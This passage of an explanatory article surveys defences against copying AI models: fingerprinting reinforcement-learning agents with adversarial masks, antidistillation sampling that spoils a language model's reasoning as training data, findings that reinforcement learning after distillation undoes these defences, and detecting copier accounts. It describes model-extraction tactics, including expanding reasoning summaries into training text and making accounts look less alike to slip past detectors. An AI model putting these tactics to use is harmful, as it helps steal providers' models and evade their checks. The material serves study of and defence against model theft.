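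Fingerprints can also support false accusations. A dishonest owner could search for masks that work on many policies and then claim that someone else's agent is a copy. In one test, such masks reached the agreement threshold against a PPO agent for Pong. Tekgul and Asokan recommend that the third party limit the size of the masks and check that they don't also reach the threshold on other independent policies.

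None of these experiments tested a copy made by imitation. Tekgul and Asokan tried Chen and colleagues' attack but couldn't get good copies. They think this may be because Chen and colleagues used simpler tasks. A fingerprint could survive imitation, since adversarial examples made on a copy sometimes work on the model it copied. But it could also disappear, because a student with new weights may not share the weaknesses that FLARE tests for.

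### Spoiling a language model's reasoning for students

A language model's written reasoning is useful to readers and to copiers. **Antidistillation sampling** tries to separate the two uses by choosing words that still lead to the right answer but make poor training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use a small model, called the proxy, to stand in for the unknown student. The expert then picks each token according to the score

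log p(token) / τ + λΔ(token)

where p is the expert's own probability and τ is the temperature. Δ estimates how much the proxy's loss on a benchmark would rise after a small training step on that token, and λ sets how much this counts. Suppose the expert gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, the probabilities become about 0.43 and 0.57, so the expert now usually picks the token that is worse to learn from.

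Calculating Δ directly would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by copying the proxy and moving the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the benchmark. A token is harmful if the worsened copy gives it a higher probability than the original proxy does. Generating each token then takes only two extra runs of a small network.

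The test used mathematics problems, an expert with 7 billion parameters, and a student from a different model family than the proxy. The expert could still answer 70% of questions correctly while training on its reasoning left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the expert's sampling temperature alone did as much damage to the student only when the expert's accuracy fell to 20%.

Honest users who want to check the expert's reasoning lose much more than the accuracy figures suggest. In the published examples, the expert's reasoning at 82% accuracy about a girl saving for a wallet was readable, apart from a small slip and a stray "beverage Stingy Betty" near the end. At 71%, the expert began its answer to a question about a painter's sales with the word "fiber" several times, followed by an apology that it was designed only for "XML-RPC requests", and then solved the problem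 correctly. At 28%, most of the text was gibberish. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

Copiers can discard text that is obviously damaged. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning and accounts for the risk of detection. Small changes may not be enough, however. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that swapping 30 tokens in a piece of reasoning had little effect on models trained on it. Its stronger method, which rewrites the reasoning, cut those models' accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark to about 10%, roughly the level of random guessing.

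### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Most tests of these defences measure the student immediately after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a capable copier would keep training the student after that point. In their experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than either method alone.

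Antidistillation sampling at three strengths lowered the expert's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made a student with half a billion parameters worse after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, students of the two milder versions did almost as well as a student of the unaltered expert, and better than one that had learned from rewards alone. Only the strongest version did lasting damage to the student, and it made the expert too bad to be worth copying or selling. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

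This is probably because reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to build on. Distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and rewards then make the successful attempts more common. Mildly spoiled reasoning seems good enough for the first step. But these students were small and were trained on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The defence might last longer for skills that are hard to reward automatically.

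Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning has a similar weakness. Javaheri and colleagues assumed a copier who sees only the summaries and final answers that companies already provide, and uses a weak model to expand them into plausible full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on the expanded text improved about as much as those trained on the original reasoning. They also tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and shared the results with all three companies before publication.

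A provider could remove more information from its responses, but honest users would lose it too. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, as does someone trying to copy the model. Javaheri and colleagues expect better results from defences that treat many responses together than from those that alter each one separately.

### Finding copiers among ordinary customers

Providers can also look for suspicious use, such as thousands of accounts that behave alike. This doesn't make the answers worse for other customers, but an honest customer who is wrongly accused can lose their account.

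A detector can flag more honest customers than copiers because copiers are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 99% of copiers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest customers. It would flag about ten honest customers for every copier it caught. A provider could reduce these errors by looking for links between accounts before banning any of them, but copiers can respond by making their accounts look less alike.

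The content of the requests may not reveal copying either. If a company forwards its own customers' questions to a rival's model, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did, the questions look ordinary because real users wrote them.

Proving that a finished model is a copy is a separate problem. Tekgul and Asokan suggest that fingerprints might work for language models, since certain fixed phrases can make some models answer any question wrongly. A phrase that affected only one model could identify it. They did not test this, and a distilled student might not share its expert's weakness. Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up hidden traits from its expert's answers, is much weaker when the two start from different weights, so those traits may not mark every student trained on the answers.
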